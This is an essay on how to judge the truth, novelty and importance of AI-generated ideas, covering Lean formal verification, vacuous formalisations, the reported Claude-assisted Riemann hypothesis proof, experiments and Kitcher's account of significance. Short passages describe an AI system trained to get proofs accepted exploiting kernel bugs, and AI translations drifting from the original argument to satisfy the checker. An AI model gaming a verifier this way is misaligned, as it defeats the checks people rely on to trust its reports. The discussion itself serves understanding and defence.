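# Judging whether AI-generated ideas in science and philosophy are true and important

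## What it means to judge an idea true, new and important

Assessing AI-generated ideas means judging which of them are true and which matter. An "idea" here is a claim, proof, hypothesis, research proposal, argument or anything similar put forward for assessment. The problem has become pressing because producing a plausible idea now takes very little effort, while the effort needed to check one has fallen much less. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified at the time.

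The labour of writing a scientific paper long served as a rough filter. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that peer review, citation and journal prestige all depended on it. Writing a plausible paper took expertise, data and time, so the paper's existence was some sign that its author was serious. Language models have removed much of that labour, but checking a paper still means finding its central claims, recovering its unstated assumptions and seeing whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Each new reader who wants to be sure has to do this again. A field can keep up only while the total time needed to check its papers stays within the time its members can give.

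In laboratory science, the cost of generating another hypothesis is approaching zero but the cost of a physical test is not, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Without more laboratory capacity and better ways of choosing what to test, automated hypotheses only add to the backlog of ideas waiting to be tested.

### Truth, justification, novelty and importance

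Reviewers usually judge several qualities of an idea at once, and an idea can have some without the others. An idea is true if what it claims is so, whether or not anyone can show it. Its justification is the proof, data or reasoning that gives somebody grounds to accept it. It is novel if nobody already knew it or had published it. Its importance, or significance, is how much it matters that people know it, judged by some stated purpose or value.

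A belief can be true without being justified. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, observes that a justified true belief that it is raining is no more true than a lucky guess. Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, discusses the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's comparison of two identical cups of good coffee, one from a reliable machine and one from a bad machine that happened to work that day. Nobody would pay extra for the cup from the reliable machine. If justification matters only as a means to truth, it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. But the comparison assumes that somebody can taste the coffee. When nobody can tell directly whether an idea is true, an assessor can rely only on its justification.

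It can be unclear whether an AI system's output is an idea that needs justification or is already evidence. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn imagine a program called AlphaPot that has learned to reconstruct broken pottery from a large collection of 3D scans. Archaeologists give it a pot whose missing pieces nobody has found, and it returns a detailed reconstruction of the whole. A sceptic would call the reconstruction a hypothesis that still needs evidence. Khosrowi and Finn argue that it is at least "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence that other evidence exists, in this case somewhere in the scans. They also explore the bolder claim that it is new evidence in its own right. On either account, the support comes largely from the program's record on pots whose original shape archaeologists know, and nothing visible in the reconstruction itself could supply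 it.

The usual example of a true but trivial idea is the number of grains of sand on a beach. Nobody sensible would go to the trouble of finding it, and Pritchard points out that few people would want it even if getting it took no effort. A defender of truth for its own sake can reply that the number has some value, though too little to notice. But suppose a person could learn either the number or a basic law of physics, and not both. Anybody curious about the world would choose the law, seemingly for reasons unrelated to its practical use. Many philosophers conclude that inquiry aims at something more than truth. Pritchard disagrees, because he thinks that preferring weighty truths is part of caring about the truth. Treanor, in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, is also wary of the argument, which he thinks seems so obvious that people state it "only impressionistically". All sides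 accept that people prefer the law, but they disagree about why.

False ideas can be important too. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine while wrongly assuming that heat is a fluid that engines never use up. William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius later kept his result, replaced the fluid theory and arrived at the second law of thermodynamics. A reviewer who only judged whether the fluid theory was true would have missed most of what was valuable in Carnot's book.

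An idea can also be true and important without being new. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported laws of inheritance in 1900 that Gregor Mendel had published in 1866. AI systems have produced many smaller cases, especially among the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), count 685 of the site's 1,105 problems as "open" at the end of October 2025. They warn that this label is unreliable because solutions are scattered across old publications. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. An AI system also produced a proof for problem 397, which Liu reports turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

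These mix-ups distort the statistics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős problems labelled "open" and human experts evaluated the results. The study classed 13 problems as addressed. The system had found existing solutions to eight of them, and its solutions to the other five seemed to be new, though Liu, describing what appears to be the same study, counts four. The ratio of 13 to 700 is therefore not a success rate, because it counts existing solutions together with new ones and nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open.

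A search also cannot prove that an idea is new. When an AI system solved Erdős problem 728, a volunteer with a good record of finding forgotten solutions looked for an earlier one and found nothing. The write-up, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), concedes that one may still exist.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems divide these properties differently. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) requires both novelty and "valueness", and an idea can have value by being correct, plausible, feasible or useful. This suits a survey of creativity, but it puts truth and importance under one heading. Ma separates novelty, significance and validity, where validity means that evidence and reasoning support the claims. In the terms above, that is justification, and a well-supported claim can still be false. *How Is Automated Research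 Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds feasibility, meaning whether anyone could carry out the proposed steps.

### The kinds of check

Five kinds of check are in common use, and fields differ in which of them they have.

| Check | Mathematics | Empirical science | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The main check on truth | Covers the mathematical parts of a theory | Shows that a conclusion follows from its premises |
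| Experiment or observation | Computation can test cases and find counterexamples | The main check on truth | Bears on factual premises only |
| Later events | Show whether others build on a result | Replications, forecasts that come true, treatments that work | Seldom settle anything |
| Expert opinion | Common for importance, and for proofs that people read | Common, especially before a test | Common |
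| Argument alone | Choice of definitions and problems | Interpretation of results | Often all there is |

A proof derives a claim from stated definitions and axioms. Mathematicians traditionally check proofs by reading them, but in formal verification a computer program checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities used this method in November 2026 to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can carry out the whole cycle of proposing and testing inside a computer. Other sciences need physical evidence at some point, so however much reasoning an AI system supplies, someone still has to run the assay or wait to see whether patients recover.

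Some questions are uncheckable, meaning that no agreed proof, experiment or later event would settle them. One example is whether a very large population of barely happy people could be better than a small, very happy one. Experts can give opinions and readers can weigh the arguments, but nothing outside the arguments will show who was right. Mathematicians face much the same kind of question when they ask whether a theorem deserves a generation's attention, even if a computer has checked the theorem itself.

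Existing tests of AI research systems mostly use problems with known answers. One common design hides a published paper and scores the system on whether it can rediscover the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that the best of them pass about twenty percent of the time. It also notes that these tests cover only what people have already found. The method therefore cannot assess new ideas, which are the ones an assessor would most want help judging.

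### Judges, proxies and reliability

A judge is any person or AI system that scores or ranks ideas. Judges often work from a proxy, something measurable that stands in for truth or importance, such as a citation count or a reviewer's rating. A proxy can be a very poor measure of what it stands in for. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark, AI Idea Bench, that uses the citations of papers related to each step of a research plan to estimate whether the steps are feasible. Those citations indicate how influential the papers are, but not whether their methods would work in the new plan or whether the steps fit together.

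Reliability is the extent to which repeated judgements of the same idea agree. Reliable judgements can still be wrong, because the judges may share a mistaken assumption. Most geologists, who shared the same assumptions about what could move a continent, wrongly rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades after he proposed it in 1912.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, scored the complexity of abstracts with a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. The formula always gives the same text the same score, so it is perfectly reliable. They then checked which preprints had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but with a worse chance among papers that showed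 signs of a language model's help. An editor who used complexity as a shortcut to quality would have been consistent, but would have tended to favor the weaker papers among a growing share of submissions. Publication is only a proxy for quality, but the same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

A stable standard gives the same verdict on the same idea across occasions, judges and presentations, and authors cannot easily game it. This is a stricter requirement than reliability. The complexity formula fails it because an author can raise the score by rewriting sentences without changing the idea. A stable standard could still measure the wrong thing, so somebody has to compare its verdicts with the property of interest. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a comparison holds only for the property it covers. If an automatic judge's verdicts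 on a paper's structure match those of experts, that is no reason to trust its verdicts on the citations.

### What changes when the author is a machine

The easiest change to count is the number of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers who took up language models posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on its counterpart for biology and 60% more on one for social science. They do not claim that the models caused the increase, and their data end in June 2024, before the stronger models arrived. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, urge more caution about the wider effect. They studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued after 2022. However, their measures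 describe how papers look, so they would not detect a false claim written in the usual format.

Fluent prose is no longer a sign of effort, and it can hide thin content. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of programs that write literature surveys. One program scored 4.42 out of 5 for content but only 1.97 out of 10 when the testers tried to answer specific questions from its text. Research proposals show a similar weakness. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) recounts work by Si and colleagues, who found that the quality of AI-generated ideas fell further than that of human ideas once people carried them out.

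Readers also see only a selection of AI results. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems. People leave failures unpublished too, but a machine can make thousands of attempts and its owner can publish only the best. Counting the best of several attempts can greatly raise a reported success rate. In a set of machine-learning competitions that Zhang and colleagues discuss, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, reached medal standard 16.9% of the time with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. Readers need to know the number of attempts to judge how much to trust the next unverified result.

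AI systems also make errors where reviewers don't expect them. Ma lists citations to papers that do not exist, code that does not match the method in the text, and results that the stated procedure did not produce. In a human author's work these would suggest fraud or gross carelessness, and a reviewer who found the difficult parts sound would not normally check for them. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a subtler error, in which a system cites the right evidence but draws the wrong forecast from it. Code can also run without doing its task correctly. On one set of 102 scientific programming tasks that Zhang and colleagues review, a model's programs ran without failure 92.2% of the time but did the task correctly 32.4% of the time.

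### Four views and three disputed questions

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about how to judge. Some would rely on proof and experiment wherever possible and withhold a verdict where neither is available. Others hold that an idea counts for little until people understand it or can use it for something they care about. In practice, many institutions defer to expert opinion, including what experts know about the author. A more recent proposal is to judge the system that produced the idea. If an AI system reasons well on questions whose answers people can check, its record may give grounds for trusting it on questions whose answers they cannot. People who hold these views disagree about whether anyone can measure importance without losing what made it worth measuring, whether human judgements are consistent enough over time and between people to serve as a standard,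 and whether people can judge work that is better than anything they could produce themselves.

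## Judging truth by proof and experiment

People who would settle truth by proof and experiment want a verdict that anybody can reproduce, whatever they think of the idea or its author. Expert readers cannot always give one. The mathematician Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, that spheres pack most tightly the way grocers stack oranges. His proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations, and referees spent years on it but could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express. Authors can be unsure too. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, according to slides by Lean (2026). Johan Commelin and his team then checked it by computer and made only minor corrections, though according to the slides they did not fully understand the proof.

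AI systems make expert reading an even weaker test, partly because their proofs can be very long. The machine-written draft behind one 2026 proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person reading ten pages a day about 68 years. The companies that announce the proofs also profit if people believe them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, points out that a reputation for research-level mathematics could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch (ACS, 2026). A sceptic can rerun a mechanical check on another machine, whatever the author's motives. The same file also gets the same result whoever submits it and however well they write, which makes the check close to a stable standard.

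### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. For example, they can write the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013.

The author first defines a whole number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The author then states that for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. Lean will accept this as a well-formed statement, just as it would accept "2 + 2 = 5", but the author has not proved anything yet.

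The proof has to produce the number k that the definition requires. Since m and n are even, there are numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. Then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), so a + b is the required k. Lean stores this argument as a small program. The program takes in evidence that m and n are even, namely a and b with their equations, and returns evidence that m + n is even. The theorem's statement acts as the program's type, a description of what it takes in and returns. Checking the proof means checking that the program has that type.

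A short piece of code called the kernel does this last check. Authors rarely write the stored program by hand; they use commands that search for the steps, or they ask a language model. Either may make mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel inspects only the finished program and applies the same check whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

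Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three, one of which is the axiom of choice. An author can add new axioms, including false ones, or skip a step with the command "sorry", but both show up in the list. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks anyone who claims a proof to show that the code compiles without errors, that the compiled code includes the file with the main theorem, and that the list contains no axioms beyond the standard three.

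If a proof passes and the kernel works as designed, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But the kernel is software, and it has had bugs. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers published two investigations of kernel bugs in August 2026. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem.

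Lean's developers responded by supplying four more kernels. A false proof would now have to get past several programs, some written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche and this proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. Lean's official kernel then checked the proof. People who distrust AI-written checkers can still use the ones that other programmers wrote.

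### A verified theorem with no content

A computer can only check the statement that somebody typed. A faithful formalisation is a computer-readable statement that means the same as the original mathematical claim. The computer cannot check whether the two meanings match, because the original claim is in a paper or in somebody's head, not in the file.

Suppose somebody wants to formalise Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By a slip, they also require the number itself to be prime:

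```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h1 : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) (h3 : Nat.Prime n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q
```

In words, if n is even, greater than 2 and prime, then n is the sum of two primes p and q. Any two of the three hypotheses can hold together, since 4 is even and greater than 2, 2 is even and prime, and 3 is prime and greater than 2. But no number satisfies all three, because the only even prime is 2.

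The proof is very short. Together, h1 and h3 imply that n = 2, which contradicts the assumption in h2 that n is greater than 2. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including the existence of p and q. Lean would accept the proof and list no suspicious axioms, because the faulty assumption is part of the theorem's statement, not an axiom. The same three hypotheses would also prove that n is *not* the sum of two primes. The theorem is true, but no number satisfies all its hypotheses, so it makes no progress toward proving Goldbach's conjecture.

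One good defence is to ask for an example of an n that satisfies the hypotheses. If nobody can find one, something is probably wrong. In a research paper, however, the statement may rest on dozens of technical definitions, and two that no reader would think to compare may contradict each other. An AI system that keeps revising its work until Lean accepts it is also more likely than a careful person to end up with such a contradiction, because the contradiction makes the theorem easy to prove.

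Misleading names and symbols cause similar trouble. Anyone can write a complicated statement and call it TheRiemannHypothesis, or redefine addition so that a familiar-looking equation means something else. Even standard conventions can surprise a newcomer. Division in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean's library defines 1/0 as 0, which makes "1/0 = 0" a theorem. A formalisation that divides by a quantity without requiring it to be nonzero may therefore be easier to prove than the intended claim.

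### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. By a referee's usual standards, the submission was very poor. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he posted a four-page statement and Lean files, with no proof that a person could read. He credited Claude with the crucial steps, and said in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument and that his own account of them "might make zero sense". The proof he released consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The figure of 250,000 pages, which news reports often give as its length, refers to a machine-written draft that he has held back as unreadable.

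The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in it. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, and it is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's files. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the export. They checked an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

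Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines. It states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this statement and the theory behind it more than a year before the proof appeared, so the people who wrote the statement had no reason to make it easy for this proof. Experts still had to judge whether the statement was faithful, but that meant checking only a few lines and the definitions beneath them, not 17 million lines of argument. Formal verification still requires some expert opinion, but here it was needed only for a question that experts could answer well.

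Alpöge also claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the checks cover less of it than some headlines suggest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of tests on all 175,187 Lean modules and the five main theorems. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that these theorems include the hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not for every wider class of functions to which it has been extended. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says some repeat checks were still running on 22 November and the completed ones had found no errors.

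The proof was useful before anyone understood it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming some version of the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the verified versions are now proved unconditionally. This is perhaps the best argument that people can establish truth separately from understanding.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute wrote these rules for proofs that people read, and the wait gives readers time to find mistakes. Two more years are unlikely to change anybody's mind about whether a proof is correct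 if several independent programs have already checked it.

### Results without a formal proof

Most AI-generated mathematics has not been checked this way. In February 2026 OpenAI entered First Proof, a challenge in which experts set ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not yet published. The entrants wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so only experts could grade them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least five of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. The company had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. An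 outsider therefore could not tell from the proofs alone how much of the success was due to the model.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, which fall into 372 families of related results, raised the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction that two others used. Papers in such a collection can share mistakes, so counting each one as a separate success will overstate what the collection achieves.

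The Indian Express, citing OpenAI's repository, reports 300 formalised main results out of the remaining 719, or about 42%. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who are learning Lean, estimates that around 45% of the papers have at least some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code, which favours formal verification, though three papers are too few to conclude much. Lee reports that OpenAI also amended several other papers because of mistakes that invalidated their results, but she does not say whether Lean had checked those. The blog post also warns that Lean code from an AI system is good evidence only after somebody has tested it in the ways described above, and says that by 12 November nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's collection.

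The remaining 419 manuscripts have no formal proof of their main result, so readers have to rely on opinion. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read a paper about a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about some of the results, and its response described at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination". Both reactions are good reasons to withhold belief, but neither identifies a false step. An unreadable paper can still be correct, and language models can make mistakes when checking proofs as well as when writing them.

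The best answer to this problem may be to formalise more proofs. That used to be impractical. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took Hales and his collaborators about 20 person-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Claude agents formalised an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. If formalisation keeps getting easier, it will become reasonable to treat an unformalised AI proof as unfinished and to ask its producer, not the referee, to finish it.

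### When the paper and the formal proof differ

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time if a suitable outside force acts on it. According to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier--Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), OpenAI's Lean files cover this result and a breakdown without any outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The company presented the files as a formalisation of the results in its papers.

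Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean files with the Navier–Stokes paper and found that the two often use different arguments. They illustrate the problem with a much easier theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The model replaced this with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiled. Anyone who took the compiled proof as a check on the original argument would have wrongly believed that the argument was sound.

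Their examples from the Navier–Stokes paper are less dramatic. One lemma concerns an operation that undoes a derivative. To control a given number of derivatives of the output, the paper's version requires control of four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. The paper's argument sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of frequency. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses a ready-made bound with an inverse fourth power. For an estimate about pressure, the Lean version differs from the paper's in both the bound and the method of proof.

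Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. A mathematician who only wants to know whether these flows can break down can therefore rely on the Lean theorem, once experts have confirmed that its statement is faithful. The mismatch matters more to someone who wants to cite the lemma with four derivatives, because that version rests only on the paper's argument, which nobody has checked by computer.

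Bastounis and colleagues trace the mismatches to how an AI system produces such translations. The system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing rewards it for following the original argument. If the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do for every case. This result concerns all possible texts and does not prevent an expert from comparing one paper with one set of Lean files. They did so for two passages and found the work slow and delicate.

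Some papers sensibly show readers which claims a computer has checked and which still depend on the authors. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) has three main theorems that Lean has verified. It identifies where the formal and written proofs take different routes, and it states that the formalisation does not cover every intermediate estimate or constant. The authors corrected the text where the formalisation exposed an error or a missing condition.

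An announcement can also claim more than the formal theorem establishes. On 26 October OpenAI said that it had proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. This included a claim to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a simpler relative that is the subject of another million-dollar problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the Lean code later released for the Yang–Mills part falls well short of what the prize problem requires. According to the post, the code shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the required properties, and the official problem description explicitly excludes a result of that kind. The author is a hostile critic, and other physicists may defend the announcement. But anyone can compare the Lean statement with the official description,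 so experts should be able to resolve the dispute without reading the whole proof.

### What a laboratory test settles

Experiments play the same role in the sciences that proofs play in mathematics, but they are less conclusive. A proof can be checked from its file alone, while an experimental result also depends on instruments, samples and background theory, any of which may be at fault. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel slightly faster than light. The result was statistically strong, and more data from the same equipment would have made it stronger, but the main cause turned out to be a badly connected optical cable that had upset the timing.

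A failed prediction is just as hard to interpret, because it shows that something in the calculation is wrong without showing which part. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had said it would be. He later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

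Experimental errors also become a serious problem when hypotheses are easy to generate and few are true. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. A laboratory tests them all with an experiment that detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. About 8 true hypotheses and 50 false ones will pass, so only about one positive result in seven will be correct. If an independent laboratory repeats the test on those that passed, about 6 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 false ones will remain. Most of the remaining hypotheses will then be true, but reaching that point takes a second round of experiments. Proof checking doesn't have this problem, because failed attempts at a proof don't make the next accepted one less trustworthy, unless the system used those attempts to look for a bug in the proof checker's kernel.

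Even a decisive experiment can't show where an idea came from. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, and a research group in Copenhagen gave an account of its own earlier work on it. A biochemist can test whether an enzyme works as claimed by mixing it with the substance it should act on, measuring the product, and repeating the test with a disabled version of the enzyme. If only the working version yields the product, the claim about the chemistry is probably true. It may still be unclear whether the enzyme does the same job inside a living cell, which requires a different experiment. To judge how much of the discovery was Claude's, people would need the group's dated notebooks and a record of what information Claude had when it contributed.

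### What a correct result leaves open

The same limit applies to proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on well-known open problems, produced by an internal version of its Astra model. They include new bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high-dimensional space and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central question in group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its existing Sol model. Astra also produced a Lean proof of each result, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

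The complaint that followed was about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians were unhappy with the company's approach. An unsigned summary, 0dev's *OpenAI's Astra AI Model Accused of Plagiarism in Mathematical Breakthroughs*, says that the disputed results are those on sphere packing and group theory, and that they closely resembled papers from 2016 and 2019 that OpenAI had not cited. If that is right, less of the thinking behind the theorems was new, though this does not affect whether they are true. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician made a similar criticism of OpenAI's earlier disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. She said that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited, and that this would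 be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of them.

Lean cannot detect such borrowing. A Lean file records which theorems a proof logically depends on, but not which papers inspired it. If a model learned a trick from a 2016 paper and proved it again from scratch, the file would contain the trick but no reference to the paper. Lean also cannot settle disputes over private work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. TNW reported Buckmaster's account of his private conversations with the company, but found no independent account that would settle the matter.

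A formal check cannot show that a result is new, either. GPT-5 had found the ten Erdős solutions in the literature, but in October 2025 an OpenAI manager presented them as answers to "previously unsolved" problems, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Checking the solutions in Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because they were correct.

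Proof and experiment give even less guidance about importance. Claude's agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems while formalising Fermat's Last Theorem and used 29,500 of them, but Lean accepted the other 800 too. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his opinion that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since everyone already accepted the theorem. Other mathematicians may value it as a demonstration or as a source of reusable code, and running the checker again cannot settle that disagreement.

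Much of moral philosophy can't be checked in these ways either. Even in mathematics, where the checks work best, they aren't enough to decide what to read. Someone with time to study five of OpenAI's manuscripts can use Lean to narrow the choice from 719 to 300, but will need some other way to choose the five.

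## Judging importance by human understanding and purposes

A mathematician with time to read only five of OpenAI's manuscripts needs some reason to prefer one true theorem to another. A common answer is that a result matters because of what people can understand, build or decide with it. If so, an idea's importance depends partly on the people who might use it, and nobody can judge it by studying the idea alone. Critics reply that a discovery's greatness doesn't depend on whether anybody appreciates it.

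### Why counting sand is not science

Someone who spends her life counting grains of sand acquires true beliefs faster than most physicists do, and she can always find more to count. If inquiry aims only at truth, she is doing very well. Anyone who thinks that inquiry aims at truth therefore has to explain what is wrong with her work.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), argues that inquiry aims at significant truths, and that significance depends on human interests. Some interests are practical, such as curing a disease or predicting a flood. Others are epistemic, meaning people want to know something, such as how life began, for its own sake. Kitcher compares theories with maps. A map of the London Underground leaves out most of the streets, and a geological map of the city leaves out the trains. Both can be accurate about what they cover, and which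 is better depends on whether the reader wants to catch a train or dig a tunnel.

Much of what scientists study seems to serve neither kind of interest. Kitcher argues that it can still be significant because significance passes from one question to another. In 1910, for example, the biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan found a fruit fly with white eyes instead of the usual red. Few people care about the eye colour of flies, but when Morgan bred from this one, its white-eyed grandchildren were all male, which suggested that the gene was on a chromosome involved in determining sex. That helped to show that chromosomes carry heredity, which in turn helped to explain why diseases such as haemophilia run in families. Kitcher draws such connections as a graph, with arrows between questions, methods and findings, and on his account the fly's eye colour matters because a chain of these arrows leads from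 it to something people care about.

Even counting sand can become important if it leads to a new way of expressing numbers. In *The Sand-Reckoner*, Archimedes estimated that it would take about 10^63 grains to fill the universe. Nobody needed this figure, but Greek numerals couldn't express a number that large, so Archimedes had to invent a system that could.

An assessor can look for the same kind of connection in an AI-generated theorem by asking which other questions it helps to answer and why people care about those. The judgement is more than a matter of taste, because the assessor may be mistaken about a connection. But people have different interests. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a panel discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich doubted that theorems have intrinsic value and said that AI companies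 value them at the moment because they make good marketing. A company that wants publicity and a mathematician who wants insight can disagree about a proof's importance without either being wrong about the proof.

In Kitcher's ideal, representatives of everyone in a society set the research agenda, rather than the interests with the most money. They learn where each line of research might lead and what other people need, revise their preferences, and then agree on what to pursue. Nobody has ever run such a deliberation in full. The ideal is useful for criticising a research agenda, but it gives an editor little help in ranking several hundred manuscripts.

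### Importance without interests

Many philosophers think Kitcher makes importance depend too much on people. They say the law of gravitation was a more important truth than any count of grains of sand, even before anyone existed to care about either. They have proposed several accounts of what makes it more important.

One of these appeals to unification. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist, gives a mathematical version of the sand problem in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. An AI system could prove that the square of any multiple of 2 is a multiple of 4, then that the square of any multiple of 3 is a multiple of 9, and so on forever. A single line of algebra covers every case: if n = km, then n² = k²m². Anyone who knows the general theorem learns nothing from the next instance. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science improves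 understanding in much the same way, by reducing the number of facts that people have to accept without explanation. Newton's theory of gravity did this by explaining Kepler's three laws of planetary motion. Kitcher defended a unification account of explanation in the 1980s, but later came to think that no single aim of this kind could define significance.

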